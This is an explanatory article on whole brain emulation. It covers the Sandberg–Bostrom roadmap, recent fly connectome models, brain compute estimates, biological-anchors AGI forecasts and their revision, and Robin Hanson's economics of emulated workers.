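# Whole brain emulation as a route to AGI and a basis for AI forecasts

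## What a whole brain emulation is and how far the work has come

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a particular brain into software. Science fiction calls this "uploading". Researchers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the model were faithful enough, it would behave as the original brain would. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons.

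Whole brain emulation could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Human brains already have general intelligence, so a good enough copy of one would have it too, even if nobody understood how it worked. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the technical roadmap whose definitions researchers still use.

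### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the word "emulation" from computer science, where a program can stand in for another machine by reproducing its low-level functions. While a simulation matches a system's outward results, an emulation also reproduces the internal causes and effects that lead to them, at some chosen level of detail.

A footnote in the roadmap makes this precise. Let a brain have an internal state *x*, inputs *I* and outputs *O*, so that

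*x*(t+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(t)) and *O*(t) = *g*(*x*(t)).

A model has its own state *X* and its own functions *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F* is the same as *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Without that condition, *G* could be designed to produce the right outputs even if the model's internal processes were nothing like the brain's.

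Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the brain grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original brain might have done.

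*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Sandberg and Bostrom had already made the same argument about a recording of someone's whole life, which would contain less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths distributed over some 10²² possible connections.

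### The idea before 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined replacing brain cells with synthetic parts without interrupting consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a central computer stores citizens' minds between lives. Philosophers such as John Searle and Derek Parfit later used copied and rebuilt brains in thought experiments, with no interest in how to build one.

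The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the first popular technical description of whole brain emulation in *Mind Children* (1988). He described software taking over from a conscious person's brain one neuron at a time. In 1989 Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful analysis, a technical report on what electron microscopes and image software would have to do to map a brain's wiring. He predicted that a complete map of something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson published the first study of how copyable minds would affect an economy.

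In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute brought Merkle, Hanson and about a dozen others to Oxford for two days. They discussed whether a whole brain emulation could be built, and kept philosophy and economics off the agenda. The roadmap grew out of that workshop.

### What the roadmap asks for

An emulation project would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into a model and run the model. For the scan, technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it up and image every piece in enough detail to follow axons only 50 nanometres thick. Translation means tracing each neuron through the images, finding its synapses, identifying its cell type and estimating the numbers the model needs, such as the strength of each synapse. Running the model requires a large computer and a simulated body and surroundings.

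Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap divides success into levels. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which counts as an emulation. At the third level, the model produces recognisable brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep. At the fourth, it shows the full range of behaviour and learning of its species. At the fifth, it keeps most of the memories and skills of the brain it was copied from, so that somebody who knew the animal could recognise it. The highest levels are filling a human job, having experiences, and being the same person, and the roadmap leaves these aside. The fourth level would be enough for AGI, because a human emulation that can learn what people learn is a general intelligence even if nobody who knew the original person would recognise it.

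The roadmap separately lists eleven levels of biological detail that a model might need to climb this ladder, adapted from a list by the workshop participant John Fiala. From level 4 onwards, each level adds to the one before it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
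| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing states of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in cell membranes |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Models further down the table require less understanding of how the brain works but more computing power. The physics of molecules is well understood, but simulating it for a whole brain would take an enormous amount of computation. A level 1 model would take little computation, but building one requires knowing what each brain region computes, and no one knows that.

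An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. This is weak evidence, because the roadmap's acknowledgements list only thirteen participants, some of them philosophers, and none had a working emulation to test their guesses. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as an open question.

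### What has to be true

The roadmap also sets out its assumptions, so that experiments can knock them down.

Whole brain emulation assumes computability, meaning that a computer can compute everything the brain does, or that any parts it cannot compute don't affect behaviour. Finding a process in neurons that affects an animal's behaviour and that no algorithm can reproduce would refute this assumption.

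Emulation requires *scale separation*, which means there is some size below which a simpler rule can replace the fine detail. Engineers can predict a laser's light without following every atom, but turbulent fluid has no such separation. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to be like turbulence at every scale, with chance molecular events constantly affecting thought. They mention an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision. A level 4 model includes single neurons, so this result only rules out coarser models.

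*Tractable components.* Scientists must be able to understand the brain's parts at the chosen level well enough to model them, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the resulting model. If scientists kept failing to model a common type of synapse, however closely they studied it, that would be evidence against the first condition.

*Builders do not need to understand the whole brain.* If a model includes every part and the local rules by which the parts affect one another, intelligence should emerge even if the builders cannot explain it. A model whose parts all pass their own tests but which still fails to behave like a brain would refute this claim. In practice, the refutation would be hard to establish, since defenders could always blame a missing part. The roadmap qualifies this claim too, stating that builders need some understanding of function to know which data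 matter.

*Brain-centredness* is the assumption that the model needs the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of it. There is already some evidence against this in flies. A connectome (a map of neurons and the synapses that join them) published in *Nature* in June 2026 traces the fly's wiring into the rest of its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* explains that local circuits do much of what biologists had attributed to central control.

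### Recording and mapping

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the task into recording living brains, mapping dead ones, and modelling. Recording was not a separate item among the roadmap's three capabilities. It is now, because a scan alone leaves too many of a model's parameters undetermined.

By one estimate, the flow of data from neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred. Calcium imaging, which uses a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active, covers around a million neurons in the mouse cortex and more than 70,000 of the roughly 100,000 in a larval zebrafish. The zebrafish recording ran for two hours at about one frame per second, but neurons can fire much faster than that. Voltage imaging can detect single spikes, and one group has used it to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons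 in one zebrafish at 200 frames per second. No laboratory has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons spike by spike. Recordings of the worm *C. elegans* cover about half its neurons, at a rate too slow to capture fast signals.

Mapping has gone better. The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, came out in 1986 after fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand, at an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron, mostly because microscopes are faster and AI traces the cells. People still have to correct the tracing, which took 33 person-years for the adult fruit fly. The resulting map of a female's brain has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, according to FlyWire, the consortium that made it. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Google Research announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which has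 about 166,000 neurons and is the largest brain map to date.

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and proofreaders have corrected only a small fraction of its 120,000 neurons. At $100 per neuron, mapping the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The short companion to the 2025 report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects a price near $1 per neuron by 2030, which would cut the cost of a human map to the order of $100 billion. That projection deserves some caution, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish's and nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain.

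### Working models

The worm is the clearest evidence that mapping a brain is not enough to emulate it. Forty years after the worm's connectome appeared, the best model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), contains 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. The model reproduces a zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and tuned the synapses until the network's activity looked right.

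Part of the explanation is that the worm's neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that act outside the synapses. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs of cells. Because of this chemical signaling, the results often differed from predictions based on the connectome. In addition, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

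The fly has been kinder to modellers. Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of its brain in 2024 with more than 127,000 neurons. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires on reaching a threshold. In outline, the voltage *V* of neuron *i* follows

τ d*V*ᵢ/dt = −(*V*ᵢ − *V*₀) + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(t),

where *s*ⱼ is the signal from neuron *j*, and the weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, with a plus sign if *j* excites and a minus sign if it inhibits, times a single constant for the whole brain. Shiu's team fitted only that constant, using what was known about one feeding circuit. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, chiefly about feeding and about grooming the antennae. That is a strong result for so crude a neuron, and the best evidence so far that wiring alone carries a lot of the function,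 at least for innate reflexes.

Researchers have modelled only parts of the mouse brain. In a May 2026 overview, the Allen Institute mentions a model of 230,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex, about a third of one per cent of the mouse's total. Simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain also exist, but they are used to test computers and don't copy any particular person's brain.

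### Why a connectome cannot learn

Nothing in the equation above changes *w*. After a thousand simulated tastes of sugar, the model would respond to the next one in the same way, apart from the effect of any voltage left over from a moment before. To learn, it would need a second equation that gives the change in each *w*ᵢⱼ from the activity of the two neurons and the chemical signals around them. Electron microscopy shows synapses as they were when the animal died. The images may preserve traces of what the animal had learned, but they do not reveal the rule by which it would have learned more. Two brains with identical maps but different rules would soon begin to differ.

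Even the fixed weights are only approximate. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a count of synapses leaves out how strong each one is, how long its signal takes to arrive and the electrical properties of the receiving cell. Biologists would have to measure these in living tissue or learn to infer them from molecules that electron microscopes mostly miss.

A human emulation without update rules might recall its childhood, but it could not learn anything after the scan, such as a new job. It would therefore fall short of the roadmap's fourth level and be a poor form of AGI.

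### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026, Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, had a digital fly brain controlling a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". He credited the result to the graph of connections, weights from synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. He called it "a real uploaded animal", but conceded that without plasticity rules it could not form long-term memories. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the announcement and contrasted the fly with earlier projects that had relied on machine learning instead of brain data.

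Two days later the company published a much more careful account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain was Shiu's 2024 model. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, also co-wrote the 2025 report. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published physics model with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. In the video the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust gathers on it, then walks on and eats.

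But the team had to improvise the connection between brain and body. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon read out only a handful: two for turning, one for forward speed, and others for grooming and feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The leg movements came from controllers that engineers had trained to imitate walking flies. The simulated fly also had a model of the visual system, but Eon describes its activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affected behaviour. The 91% figure matches the score of Shiu's model in 2024, which had no body.

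Neuroscientists objected mainly to the walking. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, whose work Eon had drawn on, argued in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, telling the magazine that the fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

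Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to fit an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. The creature walked like a fly. Since no worm brain has controlled legs, realistic walking cannot be evidence that the brain behind it is realistic.

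Part of Eon's fly simulation holds up. Nobody trained the brain model to connect sugar with feeding or dust with grooming. Those responses came from the wiring, and experiments on real flies support them. But that work dates from 2024. Eon added the closed loop, in which the body's movements change what the brain senses every 15 milliseconds. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested an obvious control, scrambling the connectome to see whether the simulated fly still does the same things, but Eon's account doesn't include one.

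Within days of the male fly's map coming out in September, hobbyists had made demonstrations of fly brains playing video games. Mineault checked the ones whose code he could find, and most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The person who made the one with the rhythm game *Beat Saber* admitted that the fly had been overtrained on one song.

In November, Mason McGill of Janelia presented a more serious attempt at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting, as 许 (2026) reported in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*. His team connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and similarly connected thousands of bristles and other sense organs, where Eon had relied on a few hand-set controls. When the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, its descending neurons showed activity like that of living flies making similar movements, and activating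 those neurons made it turn. This is a better test than a video of walking because it compares the model's neural activity with that of living flies. The team still uses machine learning to fill in what the connectome lacks, and other laboratories are waiting for the model's release to try it.

Success with flies may also carry over poorly to larger brains. Fly brains vary little between individuals, and Mineault notes that their wiring drives most of what they do, whereas much of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning. The missing update rules would therefore limit a mouse emulation far more than a fly emulation.

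## The computing an emulation needs, and its use in forecasts

Even with good update rules, an emulation needs a computer fast enough to run it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the necessary speed at each level of emulation with one multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of entities × operations per entity per time step × time steps per second.

An entity is anything the model tracks, such as a connection between neurons or the concentration of a molecule. An operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The memory needed is the number of entities times the bytes each one takes up.

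Sandberg and Bostrom turned these figures into dates by assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper at its past rate and working out when $1 million would buy enough. They used two rates because performance per dollar had grown tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | Year at $1 million, commodity trend | Year at $1 million, supercomputer trend |
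|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Populations of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Ion channels and voltages | 10,000 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Small molecules | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

### Checking the arithmetic and the dates

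For level 4, the roadmap lists 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per entity and 1,000 time steps per second, and gives a total of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If every connection needs 10 operations, the total should be 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the printed figure. If only the neurons need 10 operations, it should be 10¹⁵. The printed figure would follow if each connection took one operation, which is reasonable for adding a weight to a running total, but the table lists 10.

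Level 5 divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, short stretches of the cell that each have their own voltage. That makes 10¹⁵ compartments, which need 10²² FLOP/s at 1,000 operations per compartment per step and 10,000 steps per second. This total counts each compartment once, although it has ten variables, while the level 6 total counts every variable separately. Sandberg and Bostrom called their inputs "quite debatable" but argued that precision hardly mattered, since a tenfold error would move a forecast date by only about five years.

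The supercomputer dates have a more serious problem. For a project with $1 billion to spend, the roadmap subtracts 19.1 years from the commodity dates and 11.1 from the supercomputer dates. A level 4 machine should then have been affordable in about 2023 on the commodity trend and about 2008 on the supercomputer trend. But the fastest computer in 2008, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, ran at 1.7 petaflops (1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), about 600 times too slow. The supercomputer dates are right only if a petaflop cost $1 million that year, and an appendix to the roadmap gives Roadrunner's price as about $100 million. Correcting for this moves every supercomputer date about seven years later.

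The commodity trend did much better. By 2024 the American supercomputer El Capitan had reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and machines of its class typically cost $600 million, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. It is fast enough for the printed level 4 figure, but not for 10¹⁹. Its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory are also less than the 8 petabytes the roadmap requires at level 4.

### Cheaper neurons and slow memory

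Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as Shiu's fly model does. The other gives each neuron five compartments, calculates the ion currents in each, and has synapses that weaken with repeated use and then recover.

Using five compartments instead of 10,000 reduces the total in the roadmap's level 5 formula to 10¹¹ × 5 × 10³ × 10⁴ = 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), by Schons, one of the two lead authors of the 2025 report, gives a close estimate of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human brain, along with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The largest AI clusters already exceed that speed in theory. The first 100,000 chips of xAI's Colossus, for example, could pass 10²⁰ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

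These figures are uncertain. For a mouse brain, the 2025 report gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while Schons gives 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, at least fifty times as much. Two to five compartments may be enough to capture how a neuron's branches process signals, but some detailed models use hundreds. Neither of the 2025 models includes long-term plasticity, so the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s estimate is for an emulation that could not form new memories.

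Moving data is now a bigger obstacle than calculating. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. The best illustration is a Fudan University simulation with 86 billion neurons. The team inferred its wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation had only 47.8 trillion synapses, well below the number in a human brain, yet it took between 65 and 119 seconds on 14,012 graphics processors to simulate one second of activity. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to processors waiting for signals from one another.

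One remedy is to update a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of 10,000 times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the computing needed by a couple of orders of magnitude. This method helps less in very active networks, or where a neuron's ion currents change continuously.

### Emulating a brain, matching it and training a match

AGI forecasts also use estimates of the brain's computing power, but they ask something different of them. It helps to separate three quantities:

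- *Emulation compute* is the speed needed to run a model of the brain's own mechanisms.
- *Matching compute* is the speed needed to run any program that performs the brain's tasks equally well, whatever happens inside it.
- *Training compute* is the total number of operations needed to produce such a program by machine learning. It is an amount, measured in FLOP, and not a speed.

Training a model can take far more computation than running it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

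Carlsmith estimated matching compute for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. His main method starts from the signals that pass between cells. If something inside a neuron never affects the signals it sends, a model can leave it out. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so spikes arrive at synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second. At 1 to 100 operations per arrival, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires takes about as many operations again, and Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within the range too, though he is less sure of that.

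This explains most of the difference from the roadmap. A level 4 emulation updates every connection 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. If a connection carries one spike a second and the model updates it only then, the computing needed falls a thousandfold, from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁵.

Carlsmith checked the range against other methods. Scaling up from the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much computing the retina is assumed to do. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which limits how much computing the brain's power supply could support. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is below 10%.

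The computing power that Carlsmith estimates is enough may be more than is necessary. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might use fewer. He consulted more than thirty experts, and warns that the way he found them may have favoured low estimates. Still, if he is roughly right, the hardware to run a human-level AI cost only about $100,000 in 2020, and the software was what was missing.

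### From the brain to a date for AGI

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate what it would take to produce that software. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first asked how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Since nobody knew, she made several guesses from biology, the "biological anchors". The central ones assume that the finished system runs at about the speed of a brain. In outline,

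training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples.

The middle term is the time horizon. A system can learn to predict the next word from examples that last about a second, but learning to run a long project might require examples that last months. Cotra tried horizons from seconds to years. A far larger anchor is the computation done by all the animal brains that have ever evolved, which *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* puts at 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI, a research institute.

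She then projected how much training developers could afford each year, based on growth in spending, falling hardware prices and better algorithms. Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP. The forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

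The roadmap's levels affect this forecast only indirectly. Carlsmith cites the roadmap and interviewed Sandberg, but he built his own range from spikes and synapses. If emulation worked only at level 6, running one would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, but AGI might still run on 10¹⁵, because a trained system doesn't need to copy the brain's chemistry. A working level 4 emulation would support a sounder inference, since it would prove that 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is enough for general intelligence. Emulation also needs no training compute in Cotra's sense, because the original brain has already done the learning. The project instead has to scan the brain and fit the model to data. Zanichelli and colleagues left fitting out of their estimates because the computing this takes varies too much to generalise.

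### What the forecast got wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejected the whole approach in the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He distrusted the anchors and argued that if existing methods of building AI would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first, making the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the result depended mostly on computing continuing to get cheaper, and pointed out that little research supported Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the forecast was overconfident because it used single fixed values for important growth rates.

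Nostalgebraist's remark about algorithms turned out to matter most. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the forecast with the record since 2020. Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices. But she had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Her main source was a study of how much less computing newer programs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Progress on that easy task had been slower than at the frontier, and Cotra had adjusted the rate down further. She had said that she spent less time on this part than on any other.

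Effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering that distance would take about 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual one.

By the same arithmetic, the forecast date depends little on the estimate of the brain's compute. At the actual growth rate, a tenfold error in the compute needed to match the brain changes the date by about a year, so the thousandfold gap between Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and the roadmap's 10¹⁸ changes it by only about three years.

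Subsequent forecasts gave earlier dates. In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version with a median of 2043, in which AI speeds up AI research. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with measured growth rates, it gave 2030. Alexander puts current AGI forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Alexander regards the history as mostly a success for the method, and he has a good case on growth in computing. The anchors are harder to judge, because nobody can check how much training AGI requires until somebody builds one. AI already handles most tasks that take people seconds, so Alexander rules out the shortest horizon, and by late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

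### When a human emulation might arrive

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated the date of the first human emulation by generating 100,000 possible futures at random. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of its three requirements does:

*T* = max(*T*hardware, *T*scanning, *T*neuroscience).

For hardware, the model picks a level of detail near level 5, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the future price of computing that eventually flattens. In the model, serious work on scanning begins within the next thirty years and takes about a decade. The timing of the neuroscience needed to interpret the scans varies much more, because Sandberg saw no good way to predict it.

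Among the futures in which emulation arrives, the median date is 2064. A quarter of the dates fall before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, with only 2.4% before 2040. Emulation never arrives in 20% of futures, because computing stops improving too soon. Using an older set of computer prices moves the median to 2059. Replacing the flattening curve with a steady exponential moves it to 2115, because the exponential follows the slower long-run trend and misses the recent speed-up. Sandberg advised readers to take the results "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

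Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of his futures. That figure now looks too high, at least if a few compartments per neuron are enough, because clusters with the raw speed needed already exist. Schons considers the lack of biological data the main obstacle.

His own forecast begins with a convincing emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not be a copy of any particular brain.

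Even Schons's optimistic date is at the late end of Alexander's range for AGI, and nearly two decades after the 2030 date from Crox's calculation. AI could speed up emulation research, as it already has with tracing neurons. But Schons doubts that it would shorten the whole project by much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast brain tissue can be prepared and imaged.

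## Hanson's economy of emulated workers, and whether emulation comes first

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, long expected the opposite order, with working emulations first and human-level AI much later. From that starting point he spent more than twenty years working out how an economy of emulated people, whom he calls "ems", would run. His argument makes four claims:

1. Engineers will emulate human brains before anyone builds equally capable *de novo* AI, meaning AI designed or trained from scratch.
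2. Once an em exists, companies can copy it cheaply.
3. Competition among copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running one.
4. The economy then grows far faster than it does today.

Only the first claim is specifically about brains. The economics would be much the same for any machine that could do human jobs at a falling price.

### The lawyer who copies herself

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson compared emulation to porting software. Programmers can move an old program to a new machine without redesigning or understanding it, as long as they know the language it is written in. He thought designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest problems engineers ever face, so computers as powerful as a brain could exist long before anyone knew how to program them to think.

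He then imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who is asked to allow a copy of herself, which someone else would pay for. She agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could also borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. She keeps agreeing to copies until the wage falls to the lowest income she would accept for one. Most uploads might refuse such offers, but because a copy needs no childhood or law school, a few willing ones are enough to soon push wages for contract lawyers down to about the least that any capable upload will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers are then copies of one person.

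The same process selects for values. People who find life worthwhile even when it is short and hard get copied most. Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gave a family of copies the best long-term return. So he didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, since those who copied themselves recklessly would lose money and eventually decline.

Ordinary people would lose their wages, but total wealth would rise, and anyone who owned a share of it could stop working and still get richer. Hanson advised readers to hold shares and property rather than rely on their earnings.

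### The growth model

Hanson put this story into equations in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper he first announced in 1998. Output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* · *L*^α · *K*^β · *M*^γ, where *L* = *H* + *U*.

Here *H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machines that can replace people. At first such machines cost too much, so *U* is zero and wages rise with output. As computers get cheaper, machine workers eventually become profitable, and investors build them until a dollar spent on one earns as much as a dollar spent on an ordinary computer. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

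Let *a* be the growth rate of technology, *h* that of the human population and *p* the rate at which computers get cheaper. The economy's growth rate is then

(*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ) before machine workers, and

(*a* + (α + γ)*p*) / (1 − β − α − γ) after them.

Labour's share, α, now multiplies the rate at which computer prices fall instead of the much slower growth of the human population. The denominator is also smaller, because the economy can now use its output to make more workers. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumed that the population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. With these values, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year.

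| Assumption | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machines can do every human job | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay exclusively human (a share of 0.05) | 27 months |
| α, β and γ all 20% higher | under 6 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 34 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 16 years |

The last two rows, which put slower price declines into Hanson's formula, show that nearly all of the acceleration depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. A version of the model in which technology improves with use is even more sensitive to its assumptions. Lowering the human share of output from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth never settles at a steady rate. The prediction that growth would speed up is much more believable than any particular number.

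In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson explained why ems would make the change sudden. He compared human jobs to land and machine abilities to a rising sea. Machines normally flood a few jobs at a time and raise the value of those still above water. But an em is about as good as a person at almost everything, so ems would flood a wide plateau of jobs at once.

That article also based a forecast on past growth rates. Hanson estimated that the hunting population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 and the industrial economy every 15, so growth sped up roughly 250-fold and then 60-fold. He wrote that another jump of this size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by those two factors gives about three weeks to three months. The forecast also relies on only two transitions and on rough population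 figures for prehistory.

### The society in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) used an economic doubling time of one month. This is much shorter than the 18 months from his formal model because he based it on the historical pattern and on how quickly today's factories could produce their own weight in machinery. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year and 17 million-fold in two.

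Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time companies have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he gave a narrower estimate, that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

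Much of the work is done by "spurs", which are copies that an em makes at the start of a working day. A spur ends or retires when its task is done, often after an hour or so. A rested em can make a thousand spurs each morning, and none of them needs to sleep. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever a spur learns is usually lost. He expects ems to think of a spur's ending as forgetting a few hours, much as people forget a drunken party.

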